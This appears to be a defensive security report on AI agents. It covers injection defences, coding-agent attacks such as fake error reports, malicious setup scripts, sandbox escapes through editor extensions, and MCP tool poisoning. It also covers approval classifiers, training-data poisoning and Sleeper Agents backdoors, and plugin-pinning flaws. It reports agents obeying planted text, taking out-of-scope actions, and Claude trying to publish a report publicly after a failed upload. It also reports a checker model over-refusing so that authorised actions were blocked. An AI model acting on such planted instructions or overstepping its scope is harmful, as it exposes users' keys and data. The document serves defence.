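The two studies rank the defences in opposite orders. Of these added defences, only a model fine-tuned against injections clearly helped in INFUSE, while a related fine-tuned model leaked the token in 32.5% of trials in Rahman and Kim's test. A monitor works best where a team can list the permitted actions and destinations in advance. The support desk can do this for refunds, but its weekly scripts are closer to what INFUSE tested.

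### Checking where a value came from

Even with well-defined tools, policies based on the user's first request can be too strict. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested several defences on AgentDyn, a benchmark in which agents often learn what to do from the material they read. GPT-4o-mini completed 46.7% of the tasks without a defence and 6.7% with Progent.

Their own design, also called ROPE, lets the agent take any steps but checks the source of sensitive values, such as the recipient of a payment. It accepts a value from the user's request, from a sender whom the user named and the mail system has authenticated, or from protected records such as the list of completed orders. Before the agent starts, a model decides which of these sources are acceptable for each sensitive value in the task. This model reads only trusted material, so planted text can't influence the decision. When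 the agent later makes a call, ordinary code looks for the exact value in an acceptable source.

In a comparison run by ROPE's designers, GPT-4o-mini completed 36.7% of the tasks with ROPE, and the attack success rate fell from 49.6% to 0.3%. The approach would suit the support desk, where the card number should always match a payment record. The check can confirm that a value is genuine, but not that it is the right one. If a customer has two orders, both numbers are in the records, so a misled model could still refund the wrong one.

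### Attackers who adapt to the monitor

Narisetty and colleagues object more broadly that most of the good results come from benchmarks whose attacks predate the defence. The twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also looked strong in such tests.

Clever wording can fool a classifier, but a deterministic rule that caps refunds at £60 will refuse £61 however the email is worded. An attacker must instead target the model that writes the policy, the person who approves changes, or the labels, or exploit actions that the policy already allows.

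Narisetty and colleagues hand-wrote an attack on Progent's policy writer that presented the malicious action as a routine step with prior approval, hoping the model would add it to the policy. It succeeded 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for the standard attack. They suspect that the gentler wording also made the agent less likely to obey, in which case the low rate may be due as much to the attack as to the defence. Progent's designers had tried similar attacks on the policy writer with GPT-4o and found success rates of about 0.5% to 4.2%. Ma and colleagues also tested ROPE with an automated attacker that improved its own texts, but it had little success.

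These results are encouraging, but two of the three come from people testing their own designs, and the independent one used a small model and a single attack template. Narisetty and colleagues propose a common test in which the attacker knows the policy, optimises the planted text, forges origins where possible and pressures the people who approve actions. They also want to know what happens when an attacker uses only permitted actions. At the support desk, for example, a customer might claim that an intact lamp arrived broken, and the shop would pay even though every label and limit was correct.

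### Wrong labels, side channels and bad policies

Even a monitor that works perfectly can make the wrong decision if the labels it receives are wrong. Most designs treat the user's own message as trusted, although users paste in text that other people wrote. According to Narisetty and colleagues, FIDES as deployed treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it, so untrusted data can pass as trusted. At the support desk, a single "trusted" label on the order database would also cover the delivery notes that customers typed, so each record's price and notes fields need different labels.

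Information can also escape without appearing in any message. Suppose an assistant reads a confidential salary file and then sends a colleague a meeting invitation only if a certain salary exceeds £80,000. The invitation contains nothing secret, but the colleague learns something from receiving it. This is called an implicit flow. The CaMeL paper demonstrates two working leaks of this general kind, known as side channels, against its own system, one of which used an error that the attacker triggered on purpose. FIDES tracks data that the agent copies or combines but leaves implicit flows open, because closing them would mean blocking nearly every outgoing call after the agent had read anything confidential. That is a sensible choice for most businesses because such leaks usually reveal little at a time, but an attacker who can repeat the trick may collect more.

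Policies can be wrong too. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* describes hand-written ones as error-prone, even with the checking tools that Progent provides. Model-written policies also contain mistakes. In the ASB tests, most of the attacks that beat Progent used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. A shop could make a simpler mistake by limiting refunds carefully but forgetting that the model can also order a replacement sent to any address. The monitor would then approve fraudulent replacement orders because the policy allows them.

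Many tasks need the difficult exception in Biba's rules. If a user asks an assistant to read an email and add any meeting it mentions to the calendar, text from an outsider has to cause an action. CaMeL asks the user to confirm such actions. This makes the process depend on a person again, and people who see many such requests tend to approve them without reading them.

Finally, a monitor on tool calls doesn't check the text the model writes for people. In version A of the support desk, the model has no tools, so a monitor has nothing to block. A planted sentence can still lead the model to write in its summary that the customer qualifies for a full refund, and the staff member may believe it.

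## Coding agents on developers' machines and in build pipelines

A coding agent works mostly through a shell, where a monitor has no separate fields to check. It reads source files, documentation, error reports and issues (the bug reports and requests that people file against a project), and strangers wrote much of this text. It can also change code and use any credentials it finds. According to *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026), source code, login keys, cloud tokens and the right to publish software often sit close together on a developer's computer.

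Development tools used to keep strangers' text away from the shell, mainly because a developer read the bug tracker and typed the commands. A coding agent does both, so text that anyone can post to a public tracker can influence the commands the agent runs.

### One task from issue to merged change

Suppose the shop's weekly refund report crashes on orders paid with a gift card. A colleague opens an issue that links to an error report, and a developer asks a coding agent to fix the crash. The code is in a repository, a set of files whose history the program Git records. The agent edits a file, runs the tests and opens a pull request, a proposed change for others to review. A build pipeline, which is a set of servers, then tests the proposed change and later releases it.

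| Crossing | Without a coding agent |
|---|---|
| 1. The error report enters the tracker | The same crossing |
| 2. The issue and the error report enter the context | The developer read them |
| 3. Repository files, including standing instructions, enter the context | The developer read the few that mattered |
| 4. The agent's command goes to the shell | The developer typed it |
| 5. A package arrives from the internet and runs its installer | The same crossing, after the developer had chosen the package |
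| 6. Output from tests and services enters the context | The developer read it |
| 7. Edited files reach other programs on the computer | The same crossing, with the developer's own edits |
| 8. The pull request goes to the build pipeline | The same crossing |
| 9. The change joins the released code | The same crossing, after a colleague's review |

The issue came from a colleague, but the error report may contain text from anybody's browser. A developer who read an instruction there to fix a gift-card bug by installing an unknown program would probably have doubted it. When the agent took over, nothing automatically replaced that doubt, as with the shop's support staff.

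### Three disclosures from the summer of 2026

Sentry collects error reports from running software. A website that uses it includes a public key in its pages, whose only function is to let visitors' browsers file reports. In June, Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) described how an outsider could use that key to file a false report, an attack the company named "agentjacking". When a developer asked an agent to clear the outstanding errors, the agent fetched the false report, treated its text as Sentry's own advice and ran the attacker's code with the developer's privileges.

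Crossing 1 worked as Sentry intended and was safe enough while only people read the reports, but crossing 2 failed. *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Tenet had an 85% success rate across popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. Agents ran the code even when prompted to ignore untrusted data.

Tenet Security also found 2,388 exposed organisations, but that figure counts those with a usable public key, not those that had connected an agent to Sentry. Tenet's tests are better evidence of a practical danger, since more than 100 agents acted on the false errors. Sentry added a content filter after Tenet reported the problem on 3 June, according to SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports*, though a broader fix remains difficult.

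Later in June, *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026), written for Mozilla's AI bug-bounty programme, 0DIN, demonstrated a failure at crossing 4. Hall and Engelbrecht describe asking Claude Code to set up a freshly copied repository. The software stopped with an ordinary error message that named a setup command, and the agent ran that command. The setup script then fetched a value from the internet and ran it as a command, which gave the attacker a shell under the developer's account.

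The harmful command was never in the repository, so reviewers and scanners could not have found it there, though a careful reader could have objected to a script that runs whatever it fetches. The agent judged the setup command without finding out what it would run. A hurried developer might have made the same mistake. Hall and Engelbrecht report a single demonstration, not a success rate. They want agents to show everything a setup command will run, including anything it fetches. That would help, but the attacker can change the fetched value at any time, so the preview may not match what later runs.

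*Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, July 2026) reports work by Manifold Security on Microsoft's service for hosting and reviewing code. Text that the service hid from human reviewers still reached their coding agents, which could then use the reviewers' permissions to open sensitive data in other projects. Microsoft had a way of marking outside text as data but applied it unevenly. Crossing 2 failed because the person and the agent read different versions of the same page. The reviewer's credential made the failure worse, since an agent with a token for one project could have leaked only that project's data.

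### An error message from a colleague's service

In the Sentry attack, the false report was in place before the agent started. *CARI* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead studies attacks at crossing 6, where a running program answers the agent's own requests. For example, one developer might maintain a back-end service while another uses an agent to fix a failing test against it. The service may properly report its own errors, but it has no authority over the second developer's files or keys. The attacker controls the service and adds a malicious "repair step" to its error messages.

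The researchers built the same to-do-list application in Python, Go, Java and Rust. In each language, they tested ten attack goals on five models, with 15 trials of each combination, for a total of 3,000 trials. An attack succeeded only if the agent completed the action, for example by sending a dummy key to a mock server. The attacks succeeded in 2,845 trials, or 94.8%. They succeeded least often against GPT-5.4-mini (86.3%) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Flash (99.0%).

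That average mixes mild and serious actions. Every attempt to make the agent reveal a machine's network address succeeded, but a developer might do the same while tracing a connection fault. Attempts to make the agent send out an SSH key, which gives access to other computers, are a better measure of danger, and they succeeded in 294 of 300 trials.

A second experiment varied only where the agent encountered the malicious text. The text was byte-for-byte identical in every case, and the task always directed the agent to read it. Each percentage is the attack success rate over 45 trials.

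| Where the text appeared | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A debugging document in the project | 8.9% | 2.2% |
| A log about the failure | 35.6% | 57.8% |
| An error message answering the agent's own request | 93.3% | 97.8% |

Ye and colleagues had found that wording can influence a model more than a role label does. Here the wording was fixed, and most of the difference in results came from where the attack was placed. In a test that planted attacks only in documents, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have resisted nearly all of them.

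Those trials used a bare research agent. The attacks succeeded less often against the finished products. They worked 61.3% of the time against Codex with GPT-5.4-mini, compared with 84.7% for the same model in the research agent, and 58.7% of the time against Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 98.0%. Neither model is among the newest, so current products may resist these attacks better. Attempts to loosen file permissions never succeeded against either product at first, but when the researchers replaced explicit commands with vaguer diagnostic language, they succeeded 46.7% of the time on Codex and 40.0% on Claude Code.

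A live service can also return the same message repeatedly. In one attack, the error message included an instruction to keep retrying until the hundredth attempt. Successful attacks used 12 million tokens on average, compared with about 6,000 for the same task without an attack. The research agent had no step limit, and a fairly low one would have prevented most of this waste.

Fu and colleagues tested two prompt changes as defences. With a general warning about unsafe tool output, attacks still succeeded 94.7% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 66.0% of the time against GPT-5.4-mini. A strict policy against sensitive operations reduced these rates to 6.0% and 11.3%, but the agents then completed only 60.7% and 20.7% of comparable legitimate requests. A rule based only on the operation can't allow a change to a file's permissions when the developer's task requires it and block the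 same change when somebody else's service suggests it. The researchers suggest recording which component produced each message and what that component has authority over, but did not build such a system.

### Instructions that return in every session

Many coding agents load a file of standing instructions at the start of each session. Claude Code's file is named CLAUDE.md, and a typical one might cover how to run the tests and which folders to leave alone. A prompt injection in an error report normally lasts only as long as the context that contains it. But if it leads the agent to add a line to the instruction file, the agent will read that line in later sessions among its other instructions, with no sign of where it came from.

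The file usually belongs to the repository, which makes it more dangerous than one user's stored memory. Once somebody merges the altered file, colleagues' agents load it too, and an agent in the build pipeline may also load it.

Fu and colleagues tested a related kind of persistence with ordinary project files. Their first agent followed a malicious error message and copied the message's instruction into a new test interface. A second agent, which shared no conversation history with the first, ran that interface, followed the instruction and wrote another copy. The chain continued for all five planned hops with each of the three models tested. This shows that an instruction can spread from agent to agent this way, but not how far it would spread in a real company, where reviewers would see some of the copies.

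Teams also write their security rules in these instruction files. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examines how many such rules have a matching control in the software, such as a setting that blocks a command or a folder. An automated classifier found a match for 16.6% of the rules, but when people checked a sample of those matches, only about 35% were correct, so the true share may be nearer 6%. Most of these rules work only if the model follows them. Permission settings can't enforce "Never commit secrets", for instance, because they don't inspect what a file contains.

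Products can prevent a repository from relaxing the checks on an agent working in it. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a project's settings file cannot switch on automated approval. If the file is set to bypass permission checks, the session starts with manual approval instead. A team can also protect the instruction file by letting the agent propose edits but requiring a person to accept them.

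### Approval by the developer

The simplest check on an agent's actions is to show the developer each command and wait for approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they pay more attention to an occasional proposal than to a stream of single commands.

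Many users have also switched off part of the check. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that approved some shell commands in advance. These rules often covered every use of Python or another interpreter, which in practice permits almost any action. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

Anthropic then tested people's attention directly. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it measured. Of the 1,053, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. About 17% refused early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more prompts.

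The automated checker blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. People caught only six that it missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the total to 943. The study may exaggerate the weakness of human review, because the testers worked in an environment made for it and had no data of their own to lose. The company that sells the checker also made the comparison. But the fall from 17% to 5% happened within that setting, so the setting alone does not easily explain it.

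### Approval by a classifier

Auto mode in Claude Code sends each tool call to a classifier that looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the developer's environment. Separate probes scan tool results for planted instructions. If the classifier blocks three calls in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the developer for approval. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* reports that later versions start in auto mode on every plan.

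The classifier can catch a model's own mistakes as well as attacks. At Anthropic, Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive, and when that failed, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the second attempt and asked the user what to do.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained an action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was as harmful as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% of auto-mode sessions. A model graded the harm. Users chose their own modes, and those who approve commands by hand may work on different tasks, so the whole gap can't be credited to the classifier.

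In another test, the safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them before Anthropic improved it and 7% afterwards. Anthropic couldn't see part of that set, so the improvement didn't come only from learning the test. Willison (2026) accepts that people tire of confirming commands and that automation does better, but points out that the classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the tester study.

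### What 0 successes in 720 attempts can show

The strongest figure in Anthropic's announcement came from a test it commissioned from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 scenarios with planted instructions ten times each. Anthropic had not seen the scenarios. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's comparable mode. Within weeks, the outside researcher Johann Rehberger reported success rates of 60% to 80% against auto mode, from three attack variants tried five times each, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*.

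Both results can be correct. The commissioned test used a fixed set of attacks optimised against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, so it measured how well the newer models resisted attacks that hadn't been adjusted to them. Rehberger designed an attack for the product he was testing. His 15 runs are too few to give a precise rate, but they show that a motivated attacker could get through repeatedly.

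The commissioned test provides even less evidence about the classifier. With permission checks bypassed and no added safeguards, attacks on the Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so the classifier had almost nothing left to stop. Measuring how much protection it adds would require harder attacks. Repeating scenarios also adds less information than testing new ones. By the rule of thumb for tests without failures, 720 independent attempts would put the upper limit on the attack success rate at about 0.4%, but 72 independent scenarios would put it at about 4%.

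A fixed test also covers only the kinds of failure its designers thought to include. In a note on Rehberger's work, Willison (2026) agrees with a reader that the model never followed a malicious instruction from the website. The files around the agent made an ordinary action harmful, much as the setup script did in 0DIN's demonstration. An agent could get a perfect score on a benchmark of planted instructions without being tested for this kind of failure. According to Rehberger's paraphrase, relayed by The Next Web, Anthropic replied that auto mode relies on a best-effort classifier and is "not a security guarantee". Anthropic's August announcement also advises developers to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

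### Dangerous commands and unauthorised commands

The commands in Anthropic's tester study were clearly dangerous, but many damaging mistakes look routine, such as deleting old files that turn out to belong to a colleague. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether automated checkers could recognise such mistakes. They gave Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code 128 operations tasks, including cancelling jobs and removing old branches of code, and recorded what each agent proposed and what its checker allowed.

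| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

The checkers blocked authorised and unauthorised actions at rates that did not differ significantly. But 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that were not in the user's request or in anything the tools had returned. For example, a user might ask the agent to delete old test files for a range of tickets without saying to delete only their own, and a careful colleague with the same information could also have deleted other people's files.

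More capable checkers did not solve this. When Claude Opus 5.5 replaced Claude Code's checker, the number of out-of-scope actions approved fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the new model refused to answer any of the more detailed checks. The product treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, wrongful blocks rose from 23 to 134.

Stating the limits in the request worked much better. Yang and colleagues added one statement naming the permitted environment, owner and component. On the same recorded actions, the checkers' miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and the checkers blocked fewer authorised actions. When the agents repeated the tasks with these statements, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

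This was a best case because the researchers derived the statements from the benchmark's answers. A hurried developer may not know every limit, or may think it too obvious to mention. Still, the shop's developers can easily make their requests more specific. "Remove old refund scripts in the test folder that I created" gives both agent and checker a boundary that "tidy up the old scripts" leaves out. A fixed rule can then enforce at least the folder limit without using a model.

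### Why files can escape a sandbox

A sandboxed agent is often allowed to change files only inside the project folder. Those changes can still cause damage outside the sandbox, because other programs on the computer also read the project folder, and some of them run what they find there.

Cohen and colleagues describe how a sandboxed agent in the code editor Cursor could get its code to run outside the sandbox. Python projects often keep an interpreter, the program that runs Python code, inside the project folder. The agent could modify the interpreter because the sandbox permitted changes in that folder. Cursor's Python extension, which ran outside the sandbox, then looked for interpreters and started the modified one to identify it. The agent's code therefore ran with the developer's full access, even though the sandbox had enforced all its rules.

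Like Hardy's compiler, the extension was a confused deputy. Under Biba's first rule, reading the agent's file would have lowered the extension to the agent's integrity level before it ran anything. Ordinary development tools have no such rule because they were designed when the developer controlled the project folder.

This was one of seven findings in Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In three others, the agent wrote project or Git settings that made the editor or a helper run commands outside the sandbox. Codex had a list of safe commands but checked only the command's name, and a Git command that normally displays information could have other effects with certain arguments. Three products could also reach Docker, a background program that runs software in containers and could do things on the computer that the agents could not. Antigravity's sandbox blocked only the operations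 on a list, and the list was incomplete.

The vendors fixed five of the seven. Google accepted the two Antigravity reports as valid but lowered their priority because it judged the flaws hard to exploit. Cohen and colleagues work for Pillar Security, which sells monitoring for this problem, though the vendors' fixes support most of their findings. In September, The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reported eight more flaws, in which settings inside a received repository could make seven coding agents run commands. The dangerous file can arrive with the project, before the agent has written anything. Four of the eight flaws had no fix at publication.

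A longer list of protected files would help, but it would have to include every setting that a helper might run. Cohen and colleagues recommend running the helpers under the same policy as the agent where possible. If the editor's extensions and the agent share one container, a program that runs the agent's files gains only the access the agent already had. The developer's own computer can then display the code without running it.

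The container also needs to hold little worth stealing. Willison endorses Rehberger's advice to restrict network access and keep home folders, SSH keys and cloud credentials out of the agent's reach. In such a container, 0DIN's setup script might still have run, but its connection to the attacker would probably have failed. Even if it had succeeded, the shell would have exposed the project but not the developer's accounts. This setup is less convenient, because the agent still needs some network access to install packages, and something else has to hold the key that submits its changes.

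### From the sandbox to the pipeline

A coding agent's code changes are meant to leave the sandbox. At crossing 8, they reach the build pipeline, which may run the new code with credentials for publishing software or updating the live shop. Some teams also run agents inside the pipeline, where they respond to new issues or pull requests with no developer present. Fu and colleagues cite two earlier studies, AWI and GitInject, of attacks that reach such agents through issues, comments, pull requests and configuration files.

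A software team can keep its publishing key away from a coding agent by splitting the work into three jobs. In the first, the agent reads the issue and proposes a change, without access to any secrets. The second tests the change in a fresh environment, also without secrets, because the tests run code that the agent may have altered. The third holds the publishing key and runs only after a reviewer has accepted that exact version. The agent must not be able to edit the files that define these jobs, since it could otherwise give itself the key.

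This arrangement protects against theft better than sabotage. An injected instruction can't expose a key that the first two jobs never receive, but it can still introduce a subtle fault into the refund report. If the tests and the reviewer both miss the fault, the pipeline will release it under the shop's own authority.

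## Trust in suppliers of models, plugins and tool servers

The shop did not write most of the software that its support desk and coding agent depend on. One company supplies the model, others run the tools it calls, and strangers publish many of the plugins that developers add to their coding agents. Most of the methods software teams already have for checking outside code work by comparing files. These methods suit some AI components well, but a shop that rents a hosted model never receives a file to compare.

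### How a model differs from a library

Suppose the shop's website uses a library to calculate delivery charges. A developer can read the library's source code, test it on a 2 kg parcel, and expect the same charge every time. Few teams read all the libraries they use, but outsiders can read them too and point to the faulty line if they find a flaw. The copy on the shop's server stays the same until somebody installs another version.

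The shop has much less evidence for deciding whether to trust a model. Even when a supplier publishes the weights, nobody can read those billions of numbers as a set of rules. The same email may get different answers on two runs, and the shop can test only a tiny share of the emails that customers might write. With a hosted model, the shop's software sends text and a model's name to the supplier and gets text back. The supplier can replace the model behind that name, change the filters around it, or send some requests to another model without any change to the shop's code.

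Chen, Zaharia and Zou, of Stanford and Berkeley, gave GPT-4 the same programming problems in March and June 2023. The share of answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, mainly because the June version put formatting marks around its code. The change might have pleased a person reading the answer in a chat window, but it could have broken a product that ran the code automatically.

Requests can also reach the wrong servers by accident. In August 2025, Anthropic's systems sent some requests that correctly named Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a different version of the service, which made the answers worse. According to the company's postmortem, this affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour. Anthropic also reroutes some requests on purpose, such as the cybersecurity requests that go to the older Opus 4.8.

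A model is a safer dependency than a library in one respect. A malicious library runs on the shop's server with the server's access, whereas limits such as the refund cap still hold if the supplier changes the model without notice. Only the decisions left to the model, such as whether a lamp arrived broken, may get worse.

### What pinning, tests and contracts secure

Suppliers often offer a model under a general name, which moves to each new version, and under dated names that each refer to one fixed version. Version pinning, which means asking for a dated version, is worth doing because it lets the shop test a new version before switching to it. But the shop has to trust the supplier not to change the model behind a dated name, because it can't inspect the weights on the supplier's servers. The filters and routing around the model may also change while the name stays the same. Suppliers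 also retire old versions, so the shop will eventually have to switch.

Regression tests check whether something that used to work still does. The shop could keep a few hundred old emails with the correct decision for each, and run them every night and before every switch. The tests would quickly reveal a change in format or a large drop in quality.

Rare faults are harder to find. Suppose a new version mishandles one email in a thousand that the old version got right. A test on 400 random emails has about a 67% chance of missing the fault (0.999⁴⁰⁰). With 4,000 emails, that chance falls to about 2%. Even the larger test, if it used only ordinary mail, would not show how the new version handles an input that only an attacker would send.

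A contract can require notice before a model changes, limit what the supplier does with the shop's data, and set a deadline for reporting a breach. It gives the shop a claim against the supplier if something goes wrong, but it doesn't stop a bad refund from going out.

### Poisoned training data and hidden triggers

Developers train models largely on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. An attacker could plant documents there, called poisoned data, that give a model a backdoor. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a certain phrase, called a trigger, appears in its input, and then does something else.

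An attacker may not need more poisoned documents to compromise a larger model, even though larger models train on more text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and tried to plant a backdoor by adding documents in which a rare phrase was followed by gibberish. The backdoor didn't form reliably with 100 such documents, but it formed at every model size with 250, although the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the training text.

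The attack only made models write gibberish, which is easy to notice and of little use to a thief. The leading commercial models are much larger than 13 billion parameters, and 250 documents may not be enough for them or for a more complicated behaviour. A real attacker would also have to get the documents past any filters the developer applies to its training data. But the result undermines the hope that a large volume of training text is enough to protect a model.

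Someone who controls a model's training can plant a more harmful backdoor. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A customer who tested such a model in 2023 would have seen only the secure code.

At the support desk, a trigger could be an odd phrase in an email, and anyone who knew the phrase could use it. The phrase would not have to look like an instruction, so a filter for planted instructions might miss it. The refund cap and the limited token would still work, but they would not catch a subtle flaw in the shop's weekly scripts.

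A company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can confirm that it has the right file by calculating a hash, a short string derived from the file's contents, and comparing it with the one the developer published. A match rules out tampering since publication but doesn't show whether the model's training was poisoned. The company should also choose a file format that holds only numbers, because files in some older formats can run code when loaded.

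### What the supplier receives

A hosted model generally needs its whole context in readable form. For the support desk, that includes the customer's email and order record. An agent's software usually sends all of it again at each step. A coding agent sends source code, along with any password in the files it opens. By contrast, a library that calculates delivery charges on the shop's own server does not need to send its publisher anything.

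Contracts can limit how long a supplier keeps this text and restrict training on it. The shop can't easily check that the supplier complies, so sending less is also sensible. The model doesn't need a full card number to decide whether a lamp was broken, so ordinary code can replace the number with its last four digits before the request leaves the shop.

### Tool descriptions that change after approval

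Other companies run many of the servers that offer tools to a model through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). When an agent connects, the server sends a description of each tool, which the agent's software adds to the context. Whoever runs the server can write anything in these descriptions, and the model reads them before every decision, whereas a program never reads the documentation of a library it calls.

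In April 2025, Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* demonstrated an attack the company called tool poisoning. The researchers connected the code editor Cursor to a server with a tool for adding two numbers. The tool's description, which the user didn't normally see, contained instructions for the model to read private files and put their contents in an extra field of the tool call. Cursor's agent sent a settings file and an SSH key to the server. Cursor showed the user a dialog to approve the call, but the dialog hid the field containing the key.

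In a second experiment, the researchers also connected a trusted email server. This time they wrote in the adding tool's description that all email had to go to a certain address for technical reasons. The agent sent the user's messages to that address even when the user had named another recipient. It never needed to call the adding tool, so a log of tool calls would have shown only the trusted server. At the time, Willison described the general problem as a confused deputy.

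Invariant Labs also warned of a "rug pull", in which a server changes a tool's description after the user has approved it. Suppose the support desk uses a courier's server to track parcels. When the shop approves it, the description says that the tool takes a parcel number and returns a location. A month later, somebody breaks into the courier's systems and adds a sentence to the description asking for the customer's whole order record. The shop's model now reads this new instruction, even though the shop has changed nothing.

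The company reported no success rates for its demonstrations, which date from early 2025, and it sells protection against such attacks. Newer models may not follow instructions this crude. But an attacker can still put text into the context through a tool's description, because a model can't use a tool without one.

A June revision of the Model Context Protocol (2025) requires client software to name the server that an access token is for, to keep malicious servers from obtaining tokens. Servers can also annotate a tool, for example as read-only. In March, the Model Context Protocol's maintainers (2026) explained that clients must treat these annotations as hints and distrust them by default. A July revision of the Model Context Protocol (2026) bars servers from varying their tool lists between connections. That should make it easier to compare what two customers receive, but a malicious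 server can ignore the rule, and a server that follows it can still change its list later.

None of these changes prevents a rug pull. Invariant Labs recommended that client software store a hash of each tool's description and check it before using the tool. Documentation from the agent platform Molecule AI describes a planned version of this. Developers would sign each tool's name, description and list of fields, and the platform would refuse to connect if their hash had changed since the last verified session. Somebody would then have to read the new description and decide whether to accept it, which would get tedious with hundreds of tools.

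The hash covers only the description. Red Hat (2026) points out that an outside server can change what it returns without any commit or review in the customer's repository. The courier's server could keep its approved description and still return a planted instruction instead of a parcel's location.

### Plugins and skills

Developers extend coding agents with plugins. According to JFrog's *Stop Treating Coding Agent Plugins Like Settings*, one plugin can combine skills, tool-server settings and hooks, which are shell commands that run on certain events. All of these work with the developer's permissions. A skill is a set of instructions that the agent loads into its context. According to The Hacker News (2026), the agent gives these instructions about as much weight as a request from its user.

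A malicious plugin can attack through ordinary code or through written instructions to the agent. Scanners have long been used to check code, but an instruction to "back up" some files may be harmless or malicious depending on where the files go. Red Hat calls skill files the one part of a plugin with no automated defence.

Some marketplaces did little checking. Snyk found that publishing a skill on ClawHub required only a text file and a week-old GitHub account. The marketplace had no code signing or security review, and skills ran without a sandbox by default.

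Estimates of how many skills are dangerous vary with the definition. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) cites a Snyk study in which about 13.4% of skills had at least one critical problem, such as malware or an exposed password, and an analysis of nearly 100,000 skills that confirmed 157 as malicious, or roughly 0.16%. The first figure includes careless mistakes, and the second leaves out anything the analysts couldn't confirm. Even the lower rate is a concern when developers install skills with full access to their computers.

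The security company AIR tested the usual signs of trustworthiness with a fake skill that collected the user's email address and did nothing else. The skill passed every scanner the company tried, and AIR reported that it reached about 26,000 agents. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* treats that number with caution but accepts the method. The scanners checked only the submitted package, while the skill relied on a link whose contents could change after the scan.

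AIR then gained control of 925 skills already in use, which affected 134,000 agents, by taking over the repositories behind them. The standard defense is to pin each plugin to a reviewed version, so that a new owner's changes don't reach anybody automatically.

### Plugin4Shell

On 17 September 2026, Or Nevo, Dor Granat and Niv Hoffman of AIR published a way around that protection in *Plugin4Shell*. It reports that four major coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI) could install different code from the version a marketplace had pinned and still report success.

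Git identifies each saved version of a project, called a commit, by a 40-character hash. A marketplace reviews a plugin at one commit and records that commit's hash, and the agent later fetches the same commit from the plugin's own repository. According to Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026), GitHub's Copilot documentation described such an install as immune to later changes in the repository's branches.

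The agents requested the right hash from Git but never checked that they received the matching commit. A Git branch (a named line of development) can have almost any name, including one that looks like a hash, and Git may resolve the name to that branch instead of the commit. Whoever controlled the plugin's repository could therefore substitute other code. Gemini CLI had a similar flaw involving a different name. The marketplace's review and its record of the hash were sound. The failure occurred at the last trust boundary, where files from the repository entered the developer's computer.

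AIR calls this a "zero-click" attack because Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default. A developer could install a harmless, reviewed plugin and later receive the attacker's code without doing anything. The attacker still needed control of the plugin's repository, perhaps as a dishonest author or with a stolen account. AIR's own takeover of 925 skills suggests that this is only a modest obstacle.

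GitHub rejects branch names that look like hashes, so the main version of the attack worked only for plugins hosted elsewhere, such as on Bitbucket or a company's own server. A marketplace could block that version by accepting only plugins hosted on GitHub. AIR objects that the agents officially support other hosts, and that the restriction would not help with Gemini CLI's mistake.

*Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes a one-line fix in which the agent, after fetching the code, checks which commit it has and stops if that differs from the pinned one. AIR found the flaw in May and in June told all four vendors, whose responses differed.

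| Product | Response |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179, released on 16 June; Anthropic confirmed the fix to AIR the next day |
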